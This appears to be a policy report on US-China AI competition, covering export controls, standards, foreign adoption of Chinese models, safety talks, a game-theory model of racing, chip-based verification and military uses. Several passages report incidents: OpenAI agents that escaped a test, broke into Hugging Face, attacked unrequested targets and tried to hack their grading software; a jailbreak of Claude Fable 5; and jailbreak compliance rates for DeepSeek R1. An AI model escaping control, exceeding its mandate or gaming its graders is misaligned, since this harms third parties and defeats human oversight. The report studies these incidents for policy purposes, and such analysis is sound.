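Chinese models released in 2027 will provide the first real test of the defences against distillation, because the strongest ones date from August 2026 or later. The November chip rule will affect the same models, so either measure could cause a longer lag. Comparing companies may help separate the two effects. Losing distillation should hurt independent laboratories such as MiniMax and Moonshot most, while losing rented chips in Southeast Asia should particularly hurt ByteDance and Alibaba.

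## Whose AI other countries adopt, and whose standards follow

A long American lead would make Chinese models harder to sell abroad, but price, chip supply and trust also affect what other countries choose. In one of Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, Chinese AI firms hardly compete outside a few autocracies. In the other, Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries. Neither scenario matched the pattern in 2026, when people around the world downloaded Chinese models in huge numbers but Chinese AI chips and data centres had almost no foreign customers.

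### Three kinds of standard

Formal technical standards are documents that committees negotiate in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. ISO has one on how an organisation should manage its AI systems. Governments often copy such standards into regulations and public contracts. A company with a large market share can afford to send engineers to the committees, and can point to a design that already works. But sales alone do not determine which standards are adopted, because each member country has one vote at ISO however little it sells.

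According to Goujon and colleagues, China usually tries a technology at home, demonstrates that it works and then promotes it as the international standard. Their best example is the upper part of the 6-gigahertz radio band, which China has reserved for mobile networks, while the United States has given the whole band to Wi-Fi. In 2025 Brazil, India and several EU countries signalled that they would follow China. Among large markets, only Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia sided with the United States. Chinese suppliers already design for the band their home customers use, so they will have a head start wherever governments make the same choice. The choice of band affects the networks that will connect robots and factories, and US chip controls have no bearing on it.

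A product becomes a de facto standard, without any vote, when so many people use it that others design their products to work with it. Developers write for Nvidia's CUDA software because most AI chips run it, and customers buy Nvidia chips because their programs already use CUDA. Customers are less tied to a particular model. DeepSeek, for instance, accepts requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so a customer can switch between the two by changing a few lines of code. Many companies already use several models at once.

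Political norms are the choices about speech and privacy that a developer builds into a product. A Chinese chatbot may refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, and if it runs on servers in China, its users' questions are subject to Chinese law. Such norms spread when customers keep the default settings. A company that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it and keep its data on its own servers, as Perplexity did with DeepSeek's R1, but someone using a free phone app can do neither.

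### Who leads in each layer

In their August 2026 comparison, Goujon and colleagues divided the technology behind AI into eight layers and scored market shares in each. They compared China with the United States and with a bloc of US partners made up of the G7, the rest of the EU and six other economies, including Taiwan and South Korea.

| Layer | Who leads | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
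| Critical raw materials | China, by a wide margin | China is the leading refiner of 19 out of 20 strategic materials |
| Energy | China | By 2030 China could power more than twice as much data centre capacity as the United States |
| Chips | US and partners, by a wide margin | They control chip-design software and the most advanced chipmaking tools |
| Cloud | US and partners, by a wide margin | American firms spent 10 times as much on data centres as Chinese firms in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023 |
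| AI models | Parity | American models perform better, but people download more Chinese ones |
| Networks | US and partners, slightly | Huawei and ZTE have about half of 5G radio equipment sales outside China and the G7 |
| Connected devices | China, by a wide margin | China had 47% of smartphone exports in 2023 |
| Applications | US and partners, by a wide margin | 37 American vendors of online business software earn over $1 billion a year from it, and no Chinese vendor does |

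The United States would look weaker on its own, because it relies on Taiwan to make its chips and on Europe and South Korea for network equipment. China comes closer than any other country to supplying every layer itself.

### Who used Chinese models in 2026

On Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, Chinese models had more than 2 billion downloads in 2025, or 41% of the total, and American models had about 1.6 billion, or 31%. Models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for roughly nine-tenths of the Chinese downloads. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because an automated system may fetch the same small model thousands of times, and a cloud company can download a large one once and serve a million customers.

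The figures for finished products look better for the United States. In June 2026, the world's 20 most popular AI apps included eight American ones with over 1.4 billion monthly users in total and 11 Chinese ones with about 1.3 billion. Those totals include users in China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT, so they overstate how popular Chinese apps are elsewhere. Among the top 20 AI websites, the 16 Western ones had more than 15 billion visits and the four Chinese ones about 1 billion.

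Businesses use Chinese models mainly to save money. Goujon and colleagues describe companies that reserve expensive American models for difficult work and send routine tasks to Chinese ones, which can cut the cost of running models by up to 90%. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, made Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and a Moonshot model the default for its engineers. Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending while using more AI, though it made other changes at the same time. Anthropic says businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones, but gives no figures.

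Jin and colleagues found that Chinese and American researchers refer to Chinese open models at similar rates in their papers, and that scientists at American companies use them too. Yet American patents, which often name Llama, ChatGPT or Claude, almost never mention Qwen or DeepSeek. The study attributes much of this gap to lawyers and compliance departments, and concludes that patents understate how much American business depends on Chinese models. Companies may also avoid those models in products they intend to patent. Coinbase's example makes the study's explanation more plausible, but it is only one company.

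American decisions have also made Chinese models more attractive. Days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, someone found a way around its safeguards, and an export-control order cut off every user. Customers abroad saw that they could lose an American model overnight, whereas nobody can take back an open-weight model they have already downloaded. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model after OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into its systems. Closed models refused to help because of their safety rules, so Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to contain the attack.

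Chinese developers earn little from this popularity because most open-weight models are free to use. Some developers now require large commercial users to negotiate a licence, and Alibaba did not release the weights of Qwen4-Max. If others do the same, foreign customers will have less reason to prefer Chinese models.

### Chinese hardware and the American export programme

Huawei has reportedly tried to sell small numbers of Ascend chips in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, but had little success because buyers feared American retaliation. The US government has also made some trade deals conditional on the partner following US export controls. It maintains that Ascend chips contain American technology and therefore violate those controls, so a country with such a deal could put it at risk by installing them.

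The United States is promoting its own AI products abroad through the American AI Exports Program, which the administration now calls "SI Exports" (for "Super Intelligence"). Under the program, groups of companies offer foreign governments a complete package, from hardware and models to security and applications. American diplomats present the packages as a menu, and the chosen groups get faster export reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, according to Stan (2026), *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*.

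The programme had received 78 applications by July, three times what officials expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials worried that they had too few staff for the work. In November the Commerce Department chose 33 groups. The 19 companies leading them include Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). Since November 30, companies have also been able to apply for support for a single deal without offering a complete package.

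A place on the list does not guarantee a sale, and some of the sales would happen without the programme. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the government should use the programme to serve its foreign policy rather than to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. The fairest test would be whether the programme wins customers who were about to choose a Chinese supplier, and few AI chip customers have been in that position.

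The largest sales come through agreements between governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes one that allows exports of tens of billions of dollars' worth of advanced chips. Even $20 billion would buy 500,000 Nvidia B300s at $40,000 each, or about 1.9 million H100-equivalents of compute. That is more than twice what Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

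### Under tight controls

Tight controls leave China with few chips to export. The AI data centres that companies have announced in India since 2025 would together need nearly 20 gigawatts of power. Huawei might produce 6 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it expands production rapidly, and those chips would draw about 13 gigawatts. Even if Huawei sent all of them to India, they would fill only about two-thirds of the planned capacity. Most would stay in China, where data centres already struggle to meet demand.

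Open-weight models do not have this problem, because foreign users run them on their own chips, often Nvidia's. Tight chip controls might add two to four months to China's lag, which would hardly matter to a company that uses a model to sort invoices. The controls would do more damage to Chinese firms that run models for foreign customers, since each customer takes up scarce computing power. Firms that hoped to serve customers from rented data centres in Southeast Asia would lose most.

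The main risk for Washington is that controls drive other countries towards Chinese suppliers. The November rule required licences for advanced chips bound for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, which gave them a reason to consider those suppliers. The Commerce Department announced the rule on the same Monday that it named its 33 export groups, and said the five countries presented a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

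The first reactions were cooperative. Singapore said it did not condone companies that used its name to evade other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). Thailand's vice minister for commerce said the country did not want to become a transit point for chips bound for China and would examine data centres more closely. Indonesia began to review the rule and asked companies how it would affect them. Malaysia had already started checking whether imported chips had left the country again. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported a Malaysian call for better guidance and support for companies that need licences.

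Cooperation makes sense for these governments while Huawei has so little to sell them. Because the rule exempts American companies, local customers can also still rent from Microsoft, though that is less help to a government that wants its own companies to own the data centres. If licences are slow or American terms are harsh, governments could grow resentful before 2028 and order from Huawei once it has chips to spare. For now, the only evidence for such a shift is that governments have an incentive to make it, and no large order is known.

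### Under transactional controls

Supporters of selling or renting chips to China expect Chinese developers to stay with American software. DeepSeek's return to Nvidia after it failed to train a model on Ascends shows how strong that preference can be. Jin and colleagues offer some evidence that restrictions weaken that preference. They counted how often developers "forked" (copied in order to modify) software projects related to language models. Around major US policy announcements, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 for projects associated with China, or about one extra copy every seven weeks, and by 0.012 for those associated with the United States. The difference between the two countries was largest around export controls.

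The increase is small, and software that a developer has copied can still run on Nvidia chips. It suggests that controls make Chinese developers want tools they can modify and run themselves, but it is weaker evidence that they are leaving CUDA. Loosening the controls might slow that change. But Beijing held back the H200s that Washington had approved, so American software would gain only as many users as Beijing allowed.

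Anthropic's second scenario raises a worse possibility, that American chips would free older Chinese ones for export. This is possible because one million H200s, about as many as the January rule would permit, would provide slightly more computing power than all the chips Huawei makes in 2026. But Chinese companies that are short of compute would probably use both. Exports would become likely only if so many American chips arrived that Huawei had trouble selling its own in China, or if Beijing decided to accept a shortage at home to gain influence abroad.

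Huawei would then have to persuade foreign customers to buy the chips. A 100-megawatt data centre full of its 910C systems would do no more work than a 40-megawatt one with Nvidia's Blackwell racks. The extra power use matters more in countries with weak grids than in China. Buyers would also still risk American retaliation, although Goujon and colleagues expect such threats to become less effective once China can offer large quantities of chips.

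The choice between tight and loose export controls will therefore probably have little effect on whose chips other countries install by 2028. Under either policy, American hardware stays far ahead and Chinese models stay cheap and easy to download, so the most likely result is a lot of Chinese software running on American chips. This supports Ding's objection that the world will not divide neatly into two complete systems. It also means the United States could set the de facto standard for hardware while China's models become the usual starting point for other developers.

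### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China is also seeking influence through diplomacy. On July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based there. The signatories include Russia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. *China, Russia, Brazil, 26 other countries to establish World AI Cooperation Organization* (Paulinus, 2026) also lists Brazil.

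The organisation's general stated aims are to promote cooperation on AI and to make the technology beneficial, safe and fair. In November, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China had ratified the agreement, that the organisation now had 38 founding members and that its work would focus on building skills and institutions in developing countries. The only source here for that briefing is a personal blog post, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026), so the new total may be unreliable.

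WAICO could affect formal standards even if it never writes any. Jin and colleagues note that Chinese policy documents already connect open-source AI with technical standards and shared interfaces. If the organisation trains officials from 30 or 40 countries using Chinese tools and examples, those officials may favour Chinese proposals at ISO and the ITU, where their countries' votes count as much as America's. This would take years, and members have made no public commitment to vote together.

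Membership does not stop a country from buying American technology either. Indonesia joined in July, and Zankore, the Indonesian cloud company that Nvidia is helping to develop, still signed its loan agreement in September. Indonesia and Brazil both joined four months before Washington's November rule put them on its licence list, so they cannot have joined in response to it. Their membership looks more like an attempt to keep good relations with both sides.

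### How fast China adopts its own technology

China's method of proving technology at home before selling it abroad depends on Chinese companies using it. Ding argues in ChinAI that China has a "diffusion deficit", meaning it is better at developing technologies than at spreading them through its economy. China has huge cloud companies such as Alibaba, for example, but Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate. If AI follows the same pattern, China could build models as good as America's and still get less out of its own. Anthropic's second scenario assumes the opposite, that China's faster adoption will more than make up for its slightly weaker models.

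Cloud computing is a good comparison for AI because many businesses get AI through the cloud or as part of online software. China lacks large business software companies, which also suggests it is at a disadvantage in supplying AI this way. Beijing wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach more than 70% of the economy by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but the targets are too vague to check.

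Other technologies have spread faster in China. It has about 1 billion 5G subscribers, compared with roughly 700 million in the United States and its partners combined, and it is the world's largest market for industrial robots. Beijing reportedly told network operators to buy most of their equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which gave them a secure home market and helped them expand abroad. The deficit may therefore be specific to office software, which millions of separate companies have to choose and learn to use. China does better when the state or a large manufacturer can order equipment.

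That would make Chinese AI more competitive abroad in factories, ports and phone networks than in offices. AI could also shrink the deficit, since cheap coding models let a company build its own software instead of subscribing to an American product. But running AI agents throughout an economy takes a lot of computing power, so tight chip controls would slow adoption within China even if they did little to stop its models from spreading abroad.

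### Whether exported technology exports authoritarian rule

Anthropic fears that Chinese AI would spread authoritarian practices to the countries that adopt it. Yoo and Mueller, the scholars whom Ding quotes in ChinAI, think this repeats the mistake behind the old American hope that the internet would spread democracy. They argue that because China, Russia and Iran adopted an open internet without becoming freer, a democracy should not become repressive by adopting a Chinese-style one. In their view, governments use technology to pursue aims they already have.

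Anthropic replies that Chinese surveillance exports have already helped foreign autocrats stifle dissent. Anthropic describes how the authorities in Xinjiang, in western China, combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications, but it does not examine any foreign case. A 2023 paper by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman on the trade in facial-recognition AI offers better evidence. It found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy the technology from China, especially in years of unrest, and that the buyers' political institutions tended to get worse at the same time. American AI exports did not follow this pattern.

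The paper does not show that the cameras caused the decline, because a government that wants more control may both buy cameras and weaken the courts. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei employees had helped officials in Uganda and Zambia spy on political opponents, which Huawei denied. But the newspaper found no sign that anything special about Huawei's equipment had made the spying possible.

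Yoo and Mueller's argument applies only to governments that have not already embraced authoritarianism, so it is consistent with most of this evidence. Exported technology may make a repressive government more effective without doing much to change what it wants. Weak democracies are the hardest case, because their leaders may be undecided and a cheap surveillance system could make repression more tempting. Chip controls, whether tight or loose, offer these countries little protection, because a facial-recognition camera network needs far less computing power than a frontier model.

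## Safety rules and US-China agreements

Anthropic expects a long American lead to make companies and governments more careful and Beijing more willing to negotiate. Critics reply that the export controls behind such a lead would make China compete harder and trust Washington less. Neither side predicted that in 2026 the two governments would set up a channel for AI emergencies while Chinese models were only months behind American ones, or that their leaders would discuss "guardrails" three days after Washington tightened its chip controls.

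### Slowing down while staying ahead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei argued for combining caution with strict export controls, and said companies must improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been speeding up the development of its successors since about the summer, and this could outrun people's ability to control them. Second, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the software grading their work. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

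Amodei proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees, much as some bank regulators place supervisors inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. They would need government help, probably because competition law often forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements on limits with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

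In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) added an outline for American legislation that included speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei still wanted talks with China "while also holding the line on export controls". He rejected a complete halt, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first.

The argument depends on American companies having enough of a lead to slow down. If they work at half speed while Chinese developers keep their usual pace, every two months delays American progress by one month and shortens the lead by one month. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The earlier estimates put the American lead in 2028 at seven or eight months under transactional controls, and 11 to 15 months if Washington tightened controls on both chips and access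 to models. The longer lead would allow about one extra year, but not two. Chinese developers would also have less to copy if American developers slowed down, so the lead might shrink somewhat more slowly.

A government with a lead may prefer to keep it. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails at the September summit because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Companies have similar motives. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably to Amodei's first essay, but in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

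Supporters also argue that the leading country has more to offer in negotiations. The United States could, for instance, sell China more chips in return for limits that inspectors can check. But this works only if Washington is willing to trade the controls away, and Amodei wants to keep them. His version of the argument relies on China's fear of falling further behind, or on both countries' fear of accidents. The transactional regime would give American negotiators more to bargain with, but it would also shorten the US lead.

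### A model of racing and safety

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, uses game theory to show when competitors neglect safety. In its model, each team has a level of skill at building AI and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Only the winner's AI matters, and its chance of avoiding disaster equals the team's safety level.

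A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster and 0 if anyone causes one. If a rival wins safely, the payoff is 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both with enmity of 0.5, and each knows that the leader is ahead by 0.2. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by going just below 0.4. That gives the follower an expected payoff of about 0.4, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.3 (half of 0.6). The follower therefore cuts its safety and overtakes. The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety to 0.4. To win, the follower would then have to go below 0.2, and letting the leader win is also worth 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. In general:

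*leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)*

The chance of disaster is 1 minus that number.

| Lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0% | 0% | 20% |

A larger lead makes the winner more careful. At an enmity of 0.5, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the chance of disaster from 60% to 20%. But if the policy that doubles the lead also doubles enmity, the chance stays at 60%. Supporters and opponents of export controls can therefore both cite this model. If its units of skill are proportional to months, going from the loosest to the tightest controls in the estimates above multiplies the lead by 1.4 to 2.1. Tight controls would make the race safer if they raised enmity by a smaller factor, but nobody knows how to measure their effect on enmity.

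In the model, more information about skill can make the race less safe. If neither team knows anyone's skill, including its own, both choose the same safety level. With two teams, enmity of 1 and skills spread evenly between 0 and 1, that level is one half. If both teams know all the skills, the winner's safety averages only a third, because the teams are often close in skill and the leader has to reduce safety to stay ahead. Knowing more about a rival's progress makes the race safer only when it reveals a big lead.

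The model's simplifications limit how well it applies to the United States and China. Its teams cannot make agreements, and its leader is ahead because of skill, not because it has held the other team back. It also treats the follower's AI as harmless, but an AI system released a year behind the frontier could still help someone attack a power grid.

Most importantly, the teams closest to each other may both be American. Export controls don't widen the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, so American companies could still race each other dangerously even if the United States had a long lead over China. Amodei's second step is meant to address this, and without that step, a lead over China might not make the companies much more cautious.

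### Beijing's reply and the case against racing

Within two days of Amodei's September essay, China's commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States sought "technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The ministry treated a chief executive's essay almost as White House policy. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, an objection Western critics have also made.

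Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, gave the most substantial reply. He said Amodei accepted that slowing AI would eventually require China's cooperation, yet wanted restrictions that would hold China back and widen the American lead. This is a problem for Amodei's plan, because China would stay behind if both countries slowed down in the same proportion. Beijing might accept that to avoid a catastrophe, but it would be more likely to agree if it got something in return.

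*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that racing has three dangers: a rival may win, the competition may start a war, and people may lose control of AI altogether. The danger of war comes partly from uncertainty. Governments cannot judge a rival's AI as easily as they can count its missiles, so both sides might enter a conflict expecting to win. A country that fears its rival is about to gain a decisive advantage may also act before that happens. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks how China would react if the United States obtained the overwhelming lead that Amodei wants.

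These arguments are about racing in general, and the US could keep tight export controls while slowing its own AI development. But the controls could still frighten China's leaders, particularly if American officials describe AI as a contest for world power. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, provoking China could start a race that might otherwise not happen. However, China may appear uninterested in racing only because it lacks the chips, in which case loosening the controls could start the race that these critics fear.

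According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said Washington wanted an AI summit because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand. Anthropic, by contrast, expects talks to go best when the United States is well ahead. The commentators had a patriotic reason to offer their explanation, but the timing fits it, because the talks took place in the year when some American analysts declared that China had caught up.

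### Checking an agreement through chips

An agreement to slow down would need a way to detect secret training runs. Ansari assessed 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least ready. They include meters inside chips, cryptographic proof of what a training run did, and hardware that stops a chip at a set limit. American, European and British rules have so far relied on companies' own figures for the compute they use.

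The meters can be small. In one design, 10,000 security blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. It is harder to protect the meters from a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. Ansari suggests copying nuclear inspection, which uses seals to show whether a government has opened a container, though they can't stop it from doing so.

Metering would be easiest to introduce while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and Ansari warns that this period is ending. Export controls may end it sooner. The US can require Nvidia to build meters into its chips, but it would need China's consent to have them built into Huawei's. This hardly matters until 2028, since Huawei's output will probably be only a few percent of Nvidia's. But the meters could not be widespread before mid-2032, and by then China may rely much less on foreign chips. The controls also give Chinese companies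 a reason to hide smuggled chips, which would make it hard to agree even on how many chips China has.

Cruder checks, based on power use and heat, work on any chip. Training BLOOM, a 2022 language model, drew about 150 kilowatts on average. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw about 140 megawatts, over 900 times as much, and infrared sensors could detect its heat. Huawei's systems are less efficient, so they would be even easier to find. Inspectors could locate a large undeclared data centre, but they could not tell from its electricity use alone whether it was training an AI model or simulating the climate.

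### What the two governments agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at their May summit in Beijing. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the planned talks would be the first US-China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration. During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to hold regular exchanges on AI's risks and benefits and to open a communication channel for AI incidents.

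The US and Chinese governments' published accounts match closely except for the name of the technology. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese State Council called it "AI" in a statement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

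Neither government has said which incidents would justify using the channel, who would staff it, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Without these details, officials could waste time in an emergency deciding whether to call. Even so, analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) thought the working groups set up at the summit could help stop disputes from escalating.

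On November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times article *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue included no commitment to slow AI development.

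Six days later, the Commerce Department announced its rule on rented chips. The rule took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Trump then told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

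In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), the Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI security risks and keep AI under human control, but it did not mention guardrails. Bessent also announced an understanding that people should remain involved in major military decisions, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

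| Measure | What is public | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | Talks on risks and benefits, with a round due in November | Political commitment by both governments |
| Incident channel (September) | A way to warn each other, with no published threshold | Political commitment by both governments |
| Sharing of testing methods (November) | Bessent expects it to happen | Statement by one government |
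| "Minimum guardrails" (November) | Trump says both leaders favour them | Statement by one government, with no definition |
| Rule on rented chips (November) | Licence requirements for chips that serve Chinese companies | Binding US regulation |

As published, none of the safety measures creates a legal duty or a penalty. Either government could ignore the channel without breaking a treaty. The chip rule, by contrast, binds any company that handles American chips, and BIS can punish violations.

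This sequence disproves the strongest claim against export controls, that they make cooperation impossible. Beijing agreed to the September alert channel 12 days after its commerce ministry denounced Amodei's essay, and Xi still met Trump in the week of the new chip rule. But China gave up almost nothing by agreeing to the channel, and it had other reasons to keep the summit friendly, including an expiring trade truce. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said the two sides might prefer to begin with something relatively easy, such as farm trade (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Nobody can tell whether the two sides would have defined the guardrails if Washington had delayed the rule.

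In November, American opposition seemed to be a bigger obstacle to stronger safety rules than China's response to the export controls. In Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi had called for shared governance rules and technical standards in July, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Supporting rules in general is easy, and Beijing has not publicly offered to let foreigners inspect its laboratories. But a longer American lead would not produce a treaty while Trump does not want one.

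### Safety in American and Chinese laboratories

Many Western claims that Chinese laboratories are careless go back to tests of DeepSeek in 2025. That September, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for American models. The tests covered one company's model from May 2025, so they are a poor guide to Chinese laboratories in late 2026.

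Moonshot has since removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training to reduce the model's ability to write working exploits. This precaution suits open-weight models. A company that runs its own model can block dangerous requests and ban users, but anyone who downloads the weights can remove such safeguards, while restoring knowledge that the model never learned is harder.

Moonshot therefore gave up some capability while it was behind and short of chips, contrary to a simple account of racing. The loss was modest, though, since most customers do not need a model that can attack computers. The decision also addressed only one kind of misuse, and it does not show how carefully Moonshot checks whether its models deceive people or resist control.

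American companies have stronger defences against misuse in some respects, because they keep their best models on their own servers. But users can still get past those defences, as someone did within days of Claude Fable 5's launch. The best-known loss of control in 2026 also happened at an American company, OpenAI, and Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents elsewhere in the industry, including at Anthropic. American laboratories run the most capable agents, so they may be the first to have new kinds of accidents, even if they are also ahead in safety research.

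Outside scrutiny of AI developers is growing in the United States. Amodei says that by November embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic, and that a White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. China has required companies to assess and register public chatbots since 2023, but its tests focus on banned political and social content. China therefore has more experience than the United States in checking models before release, though less of that checking covers the risks that worry Amodei.

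Tight chip controls would delay dangerous capabilities in China and give both governments more time to prepare, but they might also lead Chinese laboratories to spend their scarce compute on training instead of safety tests. An American lead also gives only temporary protection from open-weight models. With a 12-month lag, a Chinese laboratory could release an open-weight model in 2028 as capable as the best American model of 2027, and anyone who downloaded it could try to remove its safeguards.

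## Military and cyber uses

Controls on advanced chips affect some military uses of AI far more than others because these uses need very different amounts of computing power. A drone can recognise a tank with a small onboard computer, while a programme that uses AI to develop new weapons may need much of a data centre. Often, the controls affect Chinese forces mainly by delaying the models they can use. How much that delay matters depends on how quickly an army can start using a new model.

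### How much compute each use needs

Drones run small models that do one job, such as following a vehicle after the pilot loses the radio link. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Orin, a computer for robots, performs about 138 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 1,100, less than a quarter of the main control threshold. Chinese companies design similar chips for cars, and a developer can train a vehicle-recognition model on a handful of ordinary graphics chips. None of the three regimes would keep this technology from the Chinese military by 2028.

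Intelligence analysis and planning need a large language model but few chips. Kimi K3.1 Pro takes up 1,400 gigabytes when stored at four bits per parameter, so two servers with eight H200 chips each can hold it and have memory left over. If those 16 chips ran at a tenth of their top speed, they could generate about 1.3 billion tokens a day, or roughly a billion words. A hundred such installations would use 1,600 chips, less than 0.1% of ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute available to Chinese firms. Even under tight controls, the army could still run such a model, though it might be an older one.

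Large cyber operations also depend more on the model's skill than on the amount of hardware. An attacker needs a substantial cluster to run thousands of AI agents at once, but the agents are of little use against a well-defended network unless the model is very good.

Weapons research needs the most compute. It takes chips to run AI systems that propose new materials or aircraft designs, and more chips to simulate the results. Anthropic expects such systems to speed up research on semiconductors, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI becomes a lead in military technology generally. If that is right, a chip shortage would directly slow Chinese weapons research, although much of the effect would come after 2028, when the designs were turned into hardware.

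TPP is a poor measure of how well a chip runs physical simulations, which often need 64-bit numbers. Nvidia cut the B300's 64-bit speed to make room for faster AI arithmetic, and the H200 is about 50 times as fast at 64-bit calculations. The H200, which Washington has been willing to license, is therefore better for some weapons simulations than the B300, which it refuses to license. This matters less militarily than it might seem, because China has built some of the world's fastest scientific supercomputers with its own processors.

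Beijing can also give its armed forces first claim on scarce chips. *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a commentary that favours stricter controls, says that Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are approved to buy American chips and are also on the Pentagon's list of firms tied to the Chinese military. Being on that list does not show that a company uses its chips for military work. But Beijing could probably get a few thousand of them for its army if it wanted to, so a national shortage would affect civilian users first.

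Renting chips under American supervision would help the Chinese army less than it would help Alibaba, because the army would not process secret intelligence on servers that an American company can inspect and switch off. The army would still gain indirectly if civilian developers moved to rented chips and left more Chinese-owned chips free for military use.

### What the two armed forces do now

Chinese strategists describe war as passing through three stages, from mechanised to "informatised" (built around networks and data) to "intelligentised", in which AI helps find targets, plan operations and control unmanned weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was on the horizon. According to Anthropic, the strategists see it as the way to catch up with the US military and eventually surpass it.

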